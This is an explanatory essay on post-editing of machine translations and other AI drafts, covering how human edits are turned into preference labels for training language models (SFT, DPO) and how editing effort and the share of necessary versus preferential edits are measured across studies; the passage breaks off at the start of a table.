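# What human corrections to machine drafts reveal about preferences and effort

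## What is post-editing, and how does an edit become a preference label?

Post-editing is the correction of machine-written text by a person. The practice developed in translation, where a translator corrects a program's output instead of translating from scratch. The European Commission and the Pan American Health Organization were among the first large institutions to use machine translation, in the late 1970s, and studies of post-editing followed in the 1980s. Each correction leaves two versions of one text, the machine's and the person's. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI writing tools, now train models on such pairs as if the person had compared both versions and chosen the second. The person might have made that choice, but they may have fixed only what they had time for.

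ISO (2017), the international standards organisation, defines post-editing as editing and correcting machine translation output. It notes that post-editing involves three texts, rather than the two in ordinary translation: the source text, the machine's output (the draft), and the editor's revision of the draft (the post-edit).

Clients order post-editing at two levels. Full post-editing aims at a publishable text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only at a text that is understandable and has the right meaning. At both levels, the editor should keep as much of the draft as possible. *A short guide to post-editing* (Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra, 2021), a textbook for translators, explains that a light editor may leave stiff style and even faulty grammar as long as the meaning is clear. Most professionals find this hard, so Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra remind them that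 nobody will pay for the extra corrections. An editor with the same tastes will therefore edit the same draft differently depending on which level the client ordered.

ISO is revising its standard. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened the draft revision to public comment in September 2026. The new title replaces "machine translation output" with the broader "non-human translation output". The draft's table of contents lists new passages on generative AI and large language models, and still includes an annex on light post-editing.

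People also post-edit outside translation, though they don't call it that. They ask a writing assistant for an email and then rewrite parts of it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people who edited a language model's drafts towards their own style. Participants who wanted to work this way again tended to rank efficiency and reliability higher than those who would rather write alone. Programmers accept a block of suggested code and change it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, who mostly kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. In clinics, software drafts a note from the recorded conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor corrects it before signing. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 such encounters in *Actionable Feedback*. Doctors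 and programmers usually have no client who orders a light or a full edit, so they decide for themselves how much to change.

### Three readings of an edit

In an invented example of what a pair of texts can hide, a program translates two sentences from a German household appliance manual, and an editor corrects the translation.

| | |
|---|---|
| Source | Beim ersten Gebrauch wird das Gerät eventuell warm. Schalten Sie es in diesem Fall aus und warten Sie zehn Minuten. |
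| Draft | During first use, the device eventually gets warm. In this case, switch it off and wait for the duration of ten minutes. |
| Post-edit | During first use, the device may get warm. In this case, turn it off and wait for the duration of ten minutes. |

The German word *eventuell* means "possibly". The draft stated this possibility as a certainty, and the editor corrected it. The edit is an error correction because the text would be wrong without it and almost any competent editor would have made it.

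Changing "switch it off" to "turn it off", by contrast, expresses a preference. "Switch it off" was accurate, grammatical and ordinary English, but this editor likes the other verb better. A colleague might have left the phrase alone or even changed "turn" to "switch".

The editor noticed that "for the duration of ten minutes" was clumsy and knew that "for ten minutes" would be better, but left it unchanged. Every edit takes keystrokes, time and thought, the customer would understand the sentence as it stood, and there were two hundred more to do. Settling for a good enough result instead of the best one is called satisficing.

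Satisficing is hard to detect because an unchanged phrase looks the same whether the editor liked it, overlooked it, or disliked it and moved on. It can also occur when the editor does make a change, such as replacing one word in a sentence when a rewrite would have been better. Even the two visible changes can be hard to classify. If the manufacturer's word list prescribes "turn off", the editor was required to change the verb, so the change doesn't reflect taste.

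Some edits fit none of these interpretations. A doctor may add a laboratory result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. Jeong and colleagues call such a change ungrounded, because nothing in the model's input supported it. The model could not have avoided the omission, and the addition is little evidence of the doctor's taste in prose.

Jeong and colleagues separate the reasons by splitting each pair into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each reflect a single intention. By that count, the manual contains two. Most training methods instead attach one label to the whole post-edit.

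### From a pair of texts to a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $y$ the text, and $x$ the input. For an edited translation, $x$ is the source text, $y_w$ is the post-edit (w for "winner"), and $y_l$ is the draft (l for "loser").

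The plainest way to learn from an edit is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the post-edit. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the post-edit, $y_{w,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{w,<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The loss shrinks as each token of the post-edit becomes more probable. "May", "turn" and "for the duration of" all become more probable. The draft does not appear in the formula, so a model trained this way cannot distinguish the words the editor chose from those the editor merely tolerated.

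Translation companies usually throw the machine draft away once they have the post-edit. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that this wastes information, because the difference between the two texts shows what the editor thought was wrong. They propose keeping both texts and treating the post-edit as preferred to the draft.

The standard mathematics of choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each text has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that a person is more likely to choose the text with the higher score:

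$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73.

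Developers used to fit a separate model to estimate these rewards and then train the language model to earn high ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate model. They began with the usual goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible without straying far from a frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That goal has a known solution. The ideal model takes the probability of each text under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the input alone. Two texts with the same input share that term, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

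$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The index $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, so $\Delta_w$ is how much the log-probability of the post-edit has risen since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same amount for the draft. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. For a given $\beta$, the DPO loss depends only on the difference $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, and it falls as that difference grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 before training, when both amounts are 0. It drops to 0.47 if the log-probability of the post-edit rises by 2 and that of the draft falls by 3, but also if the log-probability of the post-edit falls by 1 and that of the draft falls by 6.

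In the appliance manual, the opening words "During first use, the device" are identical in both texts, so their probabilities cancel exactly. "For the duration of ten minutes" comes after the changes, so its probabilities differ slightly between the two texts, but they nearly cancel too. Under DPO, the model therefore learns almost nothing about this clumsy phrase, whereas SFT would teach the model to use it. If a draft is unedited, the winner and loser are the same text, so the loss stays constant and the model learns nothing from the pair. A dataset can lose many pairs this way. In the English–Russian set that Berger and colleagues used, 5,263 of 9,290 drafts were unedited, compared with 448 of 7,000 in their English–German set.

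Berger and colleagues measured how often a model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability than the draft, leaving out unedited drafts. On German test data, the starting model did so for 57.8 per cent of pairs. SFT raised this to 61.7 per cent. It also made the drafts more probable, although the model never saw them in training, because the two texts are so similar that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Following SFT with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one, raised the figure to 69.9 per cent, though the model still gave the draft the higher probability in about three pairs in ten. Combining SFT with a preference method also gave the best scores for translation quality.

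### What the label assumes

Rafailov and colleagues had in mind the usual procedure, in which the model writes both texts and an annotator says which is better. An edit pair includes no such judgment. Berger and colleagues argue that the editor prefers the post-edit because the editor wrote it to improve on the draft.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) states the condition under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds for edits. People must change text A into text B more often than B into A, by the same ratio as B is more probable than A under an ideal model. This is easy to believe for the change from "eventually gets" to "may get", since nobody who knows German would make the reverse edit. An editor who would change "turn" into "switch" as readily as the reverse has a ratio of one, which means no preference. A log of edits records only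 the change that was made, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The label can also be read as a weak claim, that the post-edit is better than the draft, or a strong one, that the post-edit is what the editor wants most. In the appliance manual, the weak claim is safe because the edit removed a serious mistranslation. The strong claim is false because the editor had a better phrase in mind and did not type it.

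SFT depends on the strong claim because it trains the model to imitate the post-edit. In theory, DPO needs only the weak one. Misra and colleagues tested the difference using language models as editors. Each simulated editor had a list of style preferences. Some edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while others applied only a random part of it. The researchers trained a model on one kind of edit or the other, then measured how much editing its new texts still needed from an editor who applied the full list. The figures are edit distances relative to text length, so lower is better.

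| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With complete edits, SFT cut the editing work on summaries by over 40 per cent. With partial edits it achieved almost nothing, as expected, because SFT trains the model to reproduce the half-finished text. DPO did equally well on emails with either kind of edit. Its results on summaries are harder to interpret, and with complete edits it did worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output, so some of that failure may be due to unstable training rather than the edits.

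The DPO formula contains only a gap, but training can widen that gap by making the post-edit more probable, which is a mistake if the model can already do better. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the drafts of older translation systems and a newer model already surpassed most of the corrected texts. The weak claim held, since the post-edits did improve on the old drafts. The strong claim failed, and Dhaipule and colleagues argue that DPO in effect relies on it, because it treats the preferred text as a target to approach. On English–Hindi translation, DPO left the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks almost unchanged (down 0.4 points, well within the noise). The researchers then changed the objective so that it tends to lower the probability of both texts, the draft's more than the post-edit's,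 while keeping the model close to its own translations and limiting how far each next-word prediction can drift. The share rose by 14.9 points. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points, and the gains came in style and fluency, the qualities for which the researchers had selected the edits. The old corrections therefore still held useful information about style, even though they were poor targets for the new model to copy.

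## How is the effort behind an edit measured?

An edit pair shows what an editor changed but not how much effort the change took. Replacing "eventually gets" with "may get" in the appliance manual takes a few keystrokes, but the editor first had to go back to the German and notice that the draft had the wrong meaning. Replacing "switch" with "turn" takes about as much typing and hardly any thought. Judging what an editor would have fixed with more time requires some measure of this effort. Researchers have several measures, which don't always give the same result.

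Most of this work starts from the three types of effort that the translation researcher Hans Krings distinguished in his 2001 book *Repairing Texts*, which Koponen (2016) explains in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*. Temporal effort is the time the editor takes. Technical effort is the physical work of making changes, such as typing, cutting and pasting. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding errors and planning corrections. Krings held that cognitive and technical effort together produce temporal effort, and that cognitive effort is the decisive part.

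People think while they type, so Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) argue in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* that treating total time as the sum of thinking time and typing time is too simple. Thinking sometimes has no effect on typing, sometimes slows it a little, and sometimes stops it. Subtracting typing time from total time therefore doesn't isolate the thinking. Researchers can measure time and keystrokes directly, but they have to infer cognitive effort.

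### Counting the changes

The most convenient measure of technical effort needs only the two texts. HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, is the fewest word-level changes that turn the draft into its post-edit, divided by the length of the post-edit. A change can insert, delete or replace one word, or move a run of neighbouring words to another place. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), who introduced the measure in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, gave every change a cost of one, however many words a move carries and however far. Here is an invented example, without punctuation because HTER counts punctuation marks as words:

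| | |
|---|---|
| Draft | let the machine cool before you open the cover for ten minutes |
| Post-edit | let the device cool for ten minutes before you open the lid |

The editor replaced "machine" with "device" and "cover" with "lid", and moved "for ten minutes". The post-edit has 12 words, so

$$\text{HTER} = \frac{2 \text{ substitutions} + 1 \text{ move}}{12 \text{ words}} = \frac{3}{12} = 0.25$$

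Without the rule about moves, shifting the phrase would take three deletions and three insertions, and the score would be 8/12, or 0.67. Because all edits have equal weight, the move, which corrects an instruction to open the machine for ten minutes, counts as much as the swap of "cover" for "lid", which may be a matter of taste.

A program computes the score from the finished texts. It first selects moves one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining differences. It then finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that resolve the differences still left. Finding the smallest possible number of edits when moves are allowed would take too long, so the score is an approximation.

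Published HTER scores don't all use the same denominator. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of independent human translations, because an annotator could otherwise lower the score by writing a longer post-edit. Lacruz and colleagues describe the denominator as the length of the draft. The choice rarely matters much when the two texts are about equally long. But if an editor deletes 10 words from a 20-word draft, HTER is 1.0 when divided by the length of the post-edit and 0.5 when divided by the length of the draft.

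HTER is based on the fewest edits that would turn one text into the other, which may not be the edits the editor made. If the editor in the example had first typed "appliance", deleted it, and then typed "device", that would have added nine letters and nine deletions to the work, but HTER would still be 0.25. Lacruz and colleagues point to an extreme case, in which the editor begins a change, changes their mind and restores the draft. HTER is then zero, although the editor both typed and thought. HTER can also overstate the physical work. An editor can remove a ten-word clause by selecting it with the mouse and pressing one key, but HTER counts ten deletions.

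Snover and colleagues designed HTER to grade translation systems, so they wanted to count the fewest changes a draft needed. Four native English speakers corrected the output of two Arabic–English systems from a 2004 evaluation, 100 sentences from each. The researchers coached them to keep the count low, and the editing tool showed the current minimum number of changes as they worked. Good corrections took three to seven minutes per sentence. The resulting scores correlated at 0.63 with the average of two judges' quality ratings, while the two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.48 with each other.

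That success depended on the coaching. Snover and colleagues warn that annotators who edit without trying to minimise the count produce much higher scores. Editors in ordinary work don't see a running count of their edits, so a high HTER in a company's records can come from a poor draft or from an editor who likes to rewrite.

### Watching the editor at work

To learn more than they can from the finished texts, researchers record the editing itself. The simplest record is editing time, which includes reading and thinking as well as typing, so Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, proposed using it to capture some of the mental work that edit counts miss. They examined whether slow sentences involve harder edits than quick ones. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing Effort* (Daems, Vandepitte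 and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2012 study found that sentences with more of the mentally demanding errors took longer, whereas the number of keystrokes was unrelated to the type of error and depended more on the individual editor.

Editing time also includes anything else the editor does while being timed, such as looking up a word in a dictionary or taking a phone call. *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* describes an experiment at a Brazilian university in which two participants answered their phones despite being asked not to. Longer sentences also take more time, so researchers often divide the time by the number of words. This doesn't account for differences between people, since a slow reader isn't necessarily struggling.

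A keystroke log records every insertion and deletion with its time, including text the editor typed and then removed. But it reflects typing habits as well as effort, since one person corrects a word's ending by changing a letter and another by retyping the word. It also doesn't record what the editor reads or considers while not typing.

Gaps between keystrokes in the log offer some evidence of how much an editor is thinking. Lacruz and colleagues count the pauses in each sentence and divide by its number of words. They set the minimum pause at 300 milliseconds because ordinary typing often leaves 150 or more between letters, so a threshold of 200 could count slow typing as thought. The average was 0.43 pauses per word with a threshold of 500 milliseconds, 0.58 with 300 and 0.71 with 200, but scores at the three thresholds were strongly correlated, at 0.90 or higher.

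Counting pauses and adding up their length can lead to opposite conclusions. Difficult edits tend to produce clusters of short pauses, which add little to the total. The pause ratio, the share of editing time spent pausing, is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Daems and colleagues found that errors in the draft had no significant effect on it, though it was higher for students than for professionals. Researchers also cannot tell from pauses alone whether the editor was solving a problem, reading ahead or distracted.

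Eye tracking helps with these silent stretches. A camera records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, on the theory that people look at a word for as long as they are processing it. More or longer fixations should then mean more mental work. But the number of fixations also grows with time, and the two were strongly correlated in the Brazilian experiment, so counting fixations may add little to timing the edit. Average fixation length avoids that problem, but Daems and colleagues found that draft errors raised the number of fixations and had no overall effect on their average length. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Fabio Alves and colleagues had ten people edit with a system that updated its suggestions as they typed, and recorded more but shorter fixations than in ordinary post-editing.

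Pupils widen under mental effort, but they react with a delay and also respond to light. Sharon O'Brien used pupil size in a 2006 study of post-editing, but two years later she judged it unsuitable for translation tasks. Light affects the accuracy of eye tracking in general, so Daems and colleagues had their participants work in a basement room with constant lighting, which is very different from correcting an email at home.

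Researchers can also ask editors to say what they are thinking as they work. Of these methods, thinking aloud comes closest to showing why an editor made a change, and an editor may also mention a phrase they dislike but decided to leave. However, talking interferes with the work, and Krings found that people worked about 30 per cent faster without it. Think-aloud reports also cover only conscious thought, so they miss corrections that an experienced editor makes automatically. Even so, Vieira (2015), in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, found that one group's think-aloud reports correlated with the eye movements and effort ratings of a comparable group that did not think aloud.

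Effort ratings are easier to collect, but their meaning depends on when the person gives them. A rating given before editing is a forecast, while one given afterwards relies on memory, and the number of changes the editor remembers making may influence it. In the Brazilian experiment, six staff members forecast how much editing each English–Portuguese draft would need, and their average forecasts correlated only moderately with the effort editors later spent.

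### Costly small edits and cheap large ones

Lacruz and colleagues compared three of these measures on the same edits. Five translation students, all native English speakers, each corrected machine translations of 90 sentences from Spanish talks. The translation systems learned from each correction as the student worked. Pauses per word correlated at 0.75 with HTER and at −0.71 with the students' ratings, on which a high number meant an easy draft.

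These correlations are strong, but even 0.75 leaves 44 per cent of the variation in pauses unexplained. The set-up also favoured a strong correlation, because the students were told to ignore style and so had little reason to make the optional changes that vary between editors. Pauses also increase with edits almost automatically, since an editor who makes more changes has more occasions to stop.

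Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, looked for sentences where the measures disagree. The drafts were Spanish translations of English news from a phrase-based statistical system, an older kind of program that assembles a translation from phrases found in existing translations. Three professional translators had rated how much editing each draft needed. Koponen picked 37 sentences in which they expected to edit at least half of the text but the actual HTER was no higher than 0.33, and compared them with 37 sentences with similar HTER that the translators had rated as easy.

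The sentences that looked hard averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, against 19 for the others. Editors had changed almost the same share of words in both groups (23 and 21 per cent), but had moved 24 per cent of the words in the hard-looking group and 15 per cent in the other. The rating correlated with sentence length (−0.51) and with moves of two or more positions (−0.53), but not significantly with changes to the words themselves. A long sentence with a phrase in the wrong place can therefore look like heavy work but need only a few changes.

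The opposite group consisted of 35 sentences with an HTER of at least 0.45 that the translators had expected to need little editing. These sentences were short, and many of their edits changed only the form of a word. If an editor makes a Spanish noun plural, its article and adjectives have to change too, so a single decision can add three or four substitutions to the count. Koponen chose extreme cases, so the correlations describe those cases and not drafts in general.

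Ratings are opinions about effort. *Relations between different types of post-editing operations, cognitive effort and temporal effort* (Popović, Lommel and colleagues, 2014) also measured editing time. It used 2,525 French–English and 1,000 English–Spanish sentences translated by statistical systems. One translator per language pair had corrected them with as few edits as possible. Changing word choice took the most time in both sets. The quickest edits were correcting word forms in English and deleting superfluous words in Spanish.

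The timings are approximate because Popović and colleagues had one time for each sentence and divided it equally among the edits. If an editor spent 30 seconds on two word choices and one move, they assigned ten seconds to each edit, even if the move took twenty. They argue that such errors average out over many sentences. Each language pair also had only one translator, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the translator's habits.

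Daems and colleagues had more editors and finer categories of error. Thirteen professionals and ten students edited Dutch translations of English newspaper articles, producing 721 post-edited sentences. The drafts came from Google Translate in January 2014, when it was still a statistical system. Agreement errors, such as an article that doesn't match its noun, raised HTER but had no separate effect on time or eye movements. Coherence errors, where the draft doesn't make logical sense, raised the time per word and the number of fixations but had no separate effect on HTER. Some changes of meaning, such as translating "donned shades" into Dutch words for "created shadows", raised both HTER and the number of fixations. Some error types were rare in these eight short texts, so the detailed results are tentative.

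An explanation for much of this is whether the editor has to consult the source text. Anyone can correct "he drink the coffee" without it. "Helen Monica helps" is a different matter, because only the source reveals who helps whom. Lacruz and colleagues call the first kind of mistake a mechanical error and the second a transfer error. The number of transfer errors per word had a correlation of 0.56 with pauses per word, against 0.43 for mechanical errors. A finer division gave a wider spread:

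| Errors the editor corrected, per word | Correlation with pauses per word |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.51 |
| Omission or addition | 0.42 |
| Syntax | 0.29 |
| Punctuation | 0.17 |
| Word form | 0.05 |

The evidence on word order conflicts. Word order mattered a great deal to Koponen's raters, but syntax errors were only weakly related to pauses. Daems and colleagues were surprised to find that word order had no separate effect on time. Perhaps a jumbled sentence looks harder to repair than it is. But Koponen, Aziz and colleagues found that word order errors were among those that slowed editors most. Daems and colleagues suggest that their category of coherence errors, which the earlier classification lacked, may have absorbed the effect.

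Koponen, Popović and colleagues, and Daems and colleagues all studied statistical systems, whose typical mistakes included wrong word endings and scrambled phrases. None of these figures comes from a language model's draft, so the ranking of error types may not hold for newer systems. Daems and colleagues planned to repeat their analysis after Google introduced neural translation for Dutch. If modern drafts have fewer mechanical errors and mostly errors of meaning remain, HTER could understate the mental work by more than it did in these experiments. This is a conjecture from the older results, and testing it would take logs of people editing modern drafts.

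### Effort on drafts that stay the same

Every unedited draft has an HTER of zero, although the editor had to read it, compare it with the source and decide to leave it alone.

The pause measures are of little use when the editor types nothing. The whole visit to the sentence is then one pause, so the pause ratio is 1 whether the editor glanced at the draft or puzzled over it for a minute. The number of pauses per word is one divided by the number of words in the sentence, so it doesn't measure effort either.

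Editing time is more informative if timing starts early enough to include reading. The Brazilian researchers timed most sentences from the moment the editor finished the previous one, which includes the reading. They timed the opening sentence of a text from the first edit, so an opening sentence left unedited would be recorded as taking no time. In the Dutch experiment, participants could see the entire text but edit only one sentence at a time. The lowest time recorded was zero seconds per word, possibly because someone read a sentence while a different one was open for editing.

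Even an accurate time can have several explanations. An editor who spends half a minute on a draft and leaves it unchanged could have checked it carefully, looked for better wording and found none, or made a change and then undone it. A keystroke log can identify the undone change, but it can't distinguish the other two because neither involves typing. Spending longer on a sentence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Vieira found that sentences on which editors spent more cognitive effort tended to end up less fluent and less faithful to the source, perhaps because they were the hardest to begin with.

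## How many edits correct errors, and how many only change the wording?

A keystroke log records how an editor changed a phrase, but not whether the phrase was wrong. To find that out, researchers compare the source, the draft and the post-edit, and judge whether each change was correct and whether it was necessary. A change is correct if the new wording is faithful to the source and free of grammar and spelling errors. If the draft was already accurate and grammatical, the change was unnecessary and is called a preferential edit.

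Whether an edit was necessary and whether it was correct are separate questions. In the appliance manual, replacing "eventually gets" with "may get" was necessary and correct, while replacing "switch" with "turn" was preferential and correct. If the editor had written "rarely gets" instead, the edit would have been necessary but wrong. If they had typed "turn it of", a preferential edit would have added a mistake to a correct sentence. Researchers can also check the unedited words for errors the editor missed.

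### Five students and 679 edited words

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, applied both questions to every word that five Finnish translation students changed in a machine translation. The source was a 385-word English text in which the BBC explains how readers can send in material. A third of the sentences came from a neural system, a third from a statistical one and a third from a rule-based one, which applies hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. All five students received the same draft and the same instructions, which called for light editing but also required correct grammar. Changes to sentence structure were allowed only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. The students had no dictionaries and no time limit, and finished in 13 to 23 minutes.

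Of the 1,715 words that Koponen and Salmi examined, the students had edited 679:

| | Correct | Incorrect | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 377 | 20 | 397 |
| Preferential | 235 | 36 | 271 |
| Mixed | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| All edits | 620 | 59 | 679 |

A mixed edit changes one word in two ways, such as its ending and its position, when only one of the changes was necessary.

Of the students' 679 edits, 620 (91 per cent) were correct, but only 377 (56 per cent) fully replaced an error with something right. Another 235 exchanged one correct wording for another. Koponen and Salmi give the share of these unnecessary edits as 34 per cent in their abstract and 38 per cent in their conclusion. They are 34.6 per cent of all edits and 38 per cent of the correct ones. Neither figure includes the 36 preferential edits that were incorrect. With those added, the students changed text they could have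 left alone in 271 cases, or 40 per cent of all edits.

Those 36 edits introduced errors into text that had none, most often because the student had deleted something. In 20 other cases, the student tried to repair a real error and failed.

The students missed 36 errors, or 3 per cent of the 1,036 words they left unedited. Most words in a usable draft are fine, so even a careless editor would get a low figure on this measure. A better base is the number of words that needed a change, which is 444 when the missed errors are added to the necessary and mixed edits. The students missed 8 per cent of those. Two thirds of the missed errors were slips of language that need not affect the meaning, but in four cases the draft had left out a word and the students did not restore the information.

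The researchers judged 84 per cent of insertions necessary, along with 70 per cent of changes to a word's form and 67 per cent of replacements with another word. But they judged 80 per cent of changes to word order and 70 per cent of deletions preferential. Finnish grammar explains much of this difference. Word order is fairly free because word endings show who does what to whom, and the pronouns "I", "we" and "you" are optional because the verb's ending usually identifies the person. Most deletions removed one of these pronouns.

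### Other drafts and other editors

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the experiment to 33 students. They rotated the three systems, so that every sentence reached some students in each system's version. Edits that exchanged one correct wording for another made up 26 per cent of all edits to the statistical drafts, 35 per cent for the neural drafts and 61 per cent for the rule-based ones. The link between an edit's type and its necessity also turned out to depend on the system:

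| Type of edit | Necessary, neural (%) | Necessary, statistical (%) | Necessary, rule-based (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 71 | 76 | 59 |
| Word form | 66 | 77 | 35 |
| Word replaced | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Deletion | 55 | 49 | 21 |
| Word order | 40 | 56 | 42 |

A rule such as "trust changes to word forms and ignore deletions" would therefore work for one system's drafts and fail for another's.

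The rule-based system translated pronouns that Finnish writers usually drop. Its draft kept all 31 pronoun subjects from the English text, while the neural draft kept four and the statistical draft five. Students deleted many of these pronouns, so they made the most edits in the rule-based drafts, but they made the fewest successful corrections there (667, against 992 in the neural drafts and 1,009 in the statistical ones).

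These deletions were unnecessary under the rules of the experiment. Koponen and colleagues suggest that when nearly everyone makes the same unnecessary change, as with these deletions, the draft probably reads badly. Only one student out of 33 changed *miten*, "how", to its synonym *kuinka*. Both changes count as preferential, but a developer would want a model to learn to drop the pronouns, while learning to use *kuinka* would only help it imitate that student.

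The distinction between essential and preferential changes comes from de Almeida's doctoral thesis, *Translating the post-editor* (2013). It tested 18 people, all but one of them translators with at least three years' experience. Eight edited 1,008 words of software documentation in French, and ten did so in Brazilian Portuguese. Preferential changes made up 25 per cent of the French results and 16 per cent of the Portuguese. These results include errors that the editors missed, although later papers quote the percentages as shares of edits. Counting only essential and preferential changes, the preferential shares are 29 and 20 per cent. Missed errors made up 11 per cent of the French results and 15 per cent of the Portuguese, or about 15 and 19 per cent of the essential changes that the drafts needed. New errors accounted for about 5 per cent of all results.

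Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) conclude in *Investigating post-editing* that experienced translators tend to overcorrect. They compared ten experienced translators with ten novices, all correcting Google's neural translations from English into Greek. The participants were asked to do a full edit but not to change the style. In a text of about 140 words, the experienced translators made eight redundant edits on average, and the novices made four.

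The experienced translators overcorrected more mainly because they changed more of the draft overall. They also made more correct and necessary edits, 26 per text against the novices' 17. Redundant edits were 21 per cent of their changes and 15 per cent of the novices', but the novices more often introduced errors into correct text, which Stasimioti and Sosoni count separately. With those edits included, changes to correct text made up 28 per cent of the experienced translators' edits and 29 per cent of the novices'.

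Knowledge of the subject also affects how people edit. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026), researchers in language technology corrected French translations of scientific abstracts, many of which they had written themselves. A group of translators and linguists corrected the same drafts, which came from three neural systems. The goal was a text fit for a French journal. The subject experts replaced correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, compared with 49 times for the translators and linguists, but they left fewer errors uncorrected (68 compared with 131).

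The published counts use different totals, but most of them can be converted to the same two percentages:

| Editors | Edits to text that was already right (% of edits) | Missed errors (% of errors needing an edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi, 5 students | 40 | 8 |
| Koponen and colleagues, 33 students, neural drafts | 37 | 4 |
| The same students, statistical drafts | 29 | 5 |
| The same students, rule-based drafts | 64 | 10 |
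| de Almeida, French | at least 28 | 15 |
| de Almeida, Portuguese | at least 18 | 19 |
| Stasimioti and Sosoni, experienced | 28 | 28 |
| Stasimioti and Sosoni, novices | 29 | 46 |
| Minder and colleagues, subject experts | 32 | 19 |
| Minder and colleagues, translators | 25 | 37 |

The figures for de Almeida are minimums because the thesis doesn't separate errors introduced into correct text from failed attempts to fix existing errors. Excluding the rule-based drafts, between a fifth and two fifths of edits changed text that was already right. That is a fairly narrow range given how much the languages, texts and instructions differed.

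The missed errors range much more widely, from 4 to 46 per cent. Some of that spread must come from the judges. The Finnish researchers accepted any accurate, grammatical wording and ignored how well the sentences fitted together, so they had fewer errors to find. A single annotator judged the Greek texts, and a stricter or more lenient one would have produced different totals.

### One draft, several post-edits

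Individual editors can differ widely from the average. Koponen and Salmi's five students had the same draft, training and instructions, yet their HTER scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. The student who edited least (E) had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, at 64 per cent, but also accounted for more than half of the missed errors. The student who edited most (B) introduced the most errors into correct text, with 17. De Almeida's participants each made between 9 and 95 preferential changes. The person who made nine also missed 60 essential changes, more than anyone else, so a low number of edits can result from inattention as well as discipline.

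Editors also disagree about whether a draft needs editing. Koponen (2013), in *This translation is not too bad*, gave 11 Finnish speakers 139 short English sentences, each with three machine translations, and asked them to choose the best one and edit it if necessary. For 78 sentences, all 11 chose the same translation. Everyone accepted it unchanged in 44 of those cases, and everyone edited it in one. In the other 33, or 42 per cent, some people edited it and others left it unchanged.

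The sentences were at most 15 words long and written in deliberately simple English, so ordinary prose would probably produce more disagreement. Editors produced ten different versions of "This apple is not too bad", which contains an idiom. Some editors had strong feelings about single words. For a question about whether someone's daughter wanted to visit a museum, three editors passed over a correct translation and repaired one with several errors, apparently because it used the verb for "want" that they preferred.

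Even when everyone agrees that a draft is wrong, they may not agree on the repair. The BBC text promises to publish contributors' names "unless you ask us not to". English can leave out the final verb, but Finnish can't, and the neural system produced *paitsi jos pyydätte meitä olemaan*, "except if you ask us to be". The five students corrected it in five ways:

| Student | Post-edit | Literal meaning |
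|---|---|---|
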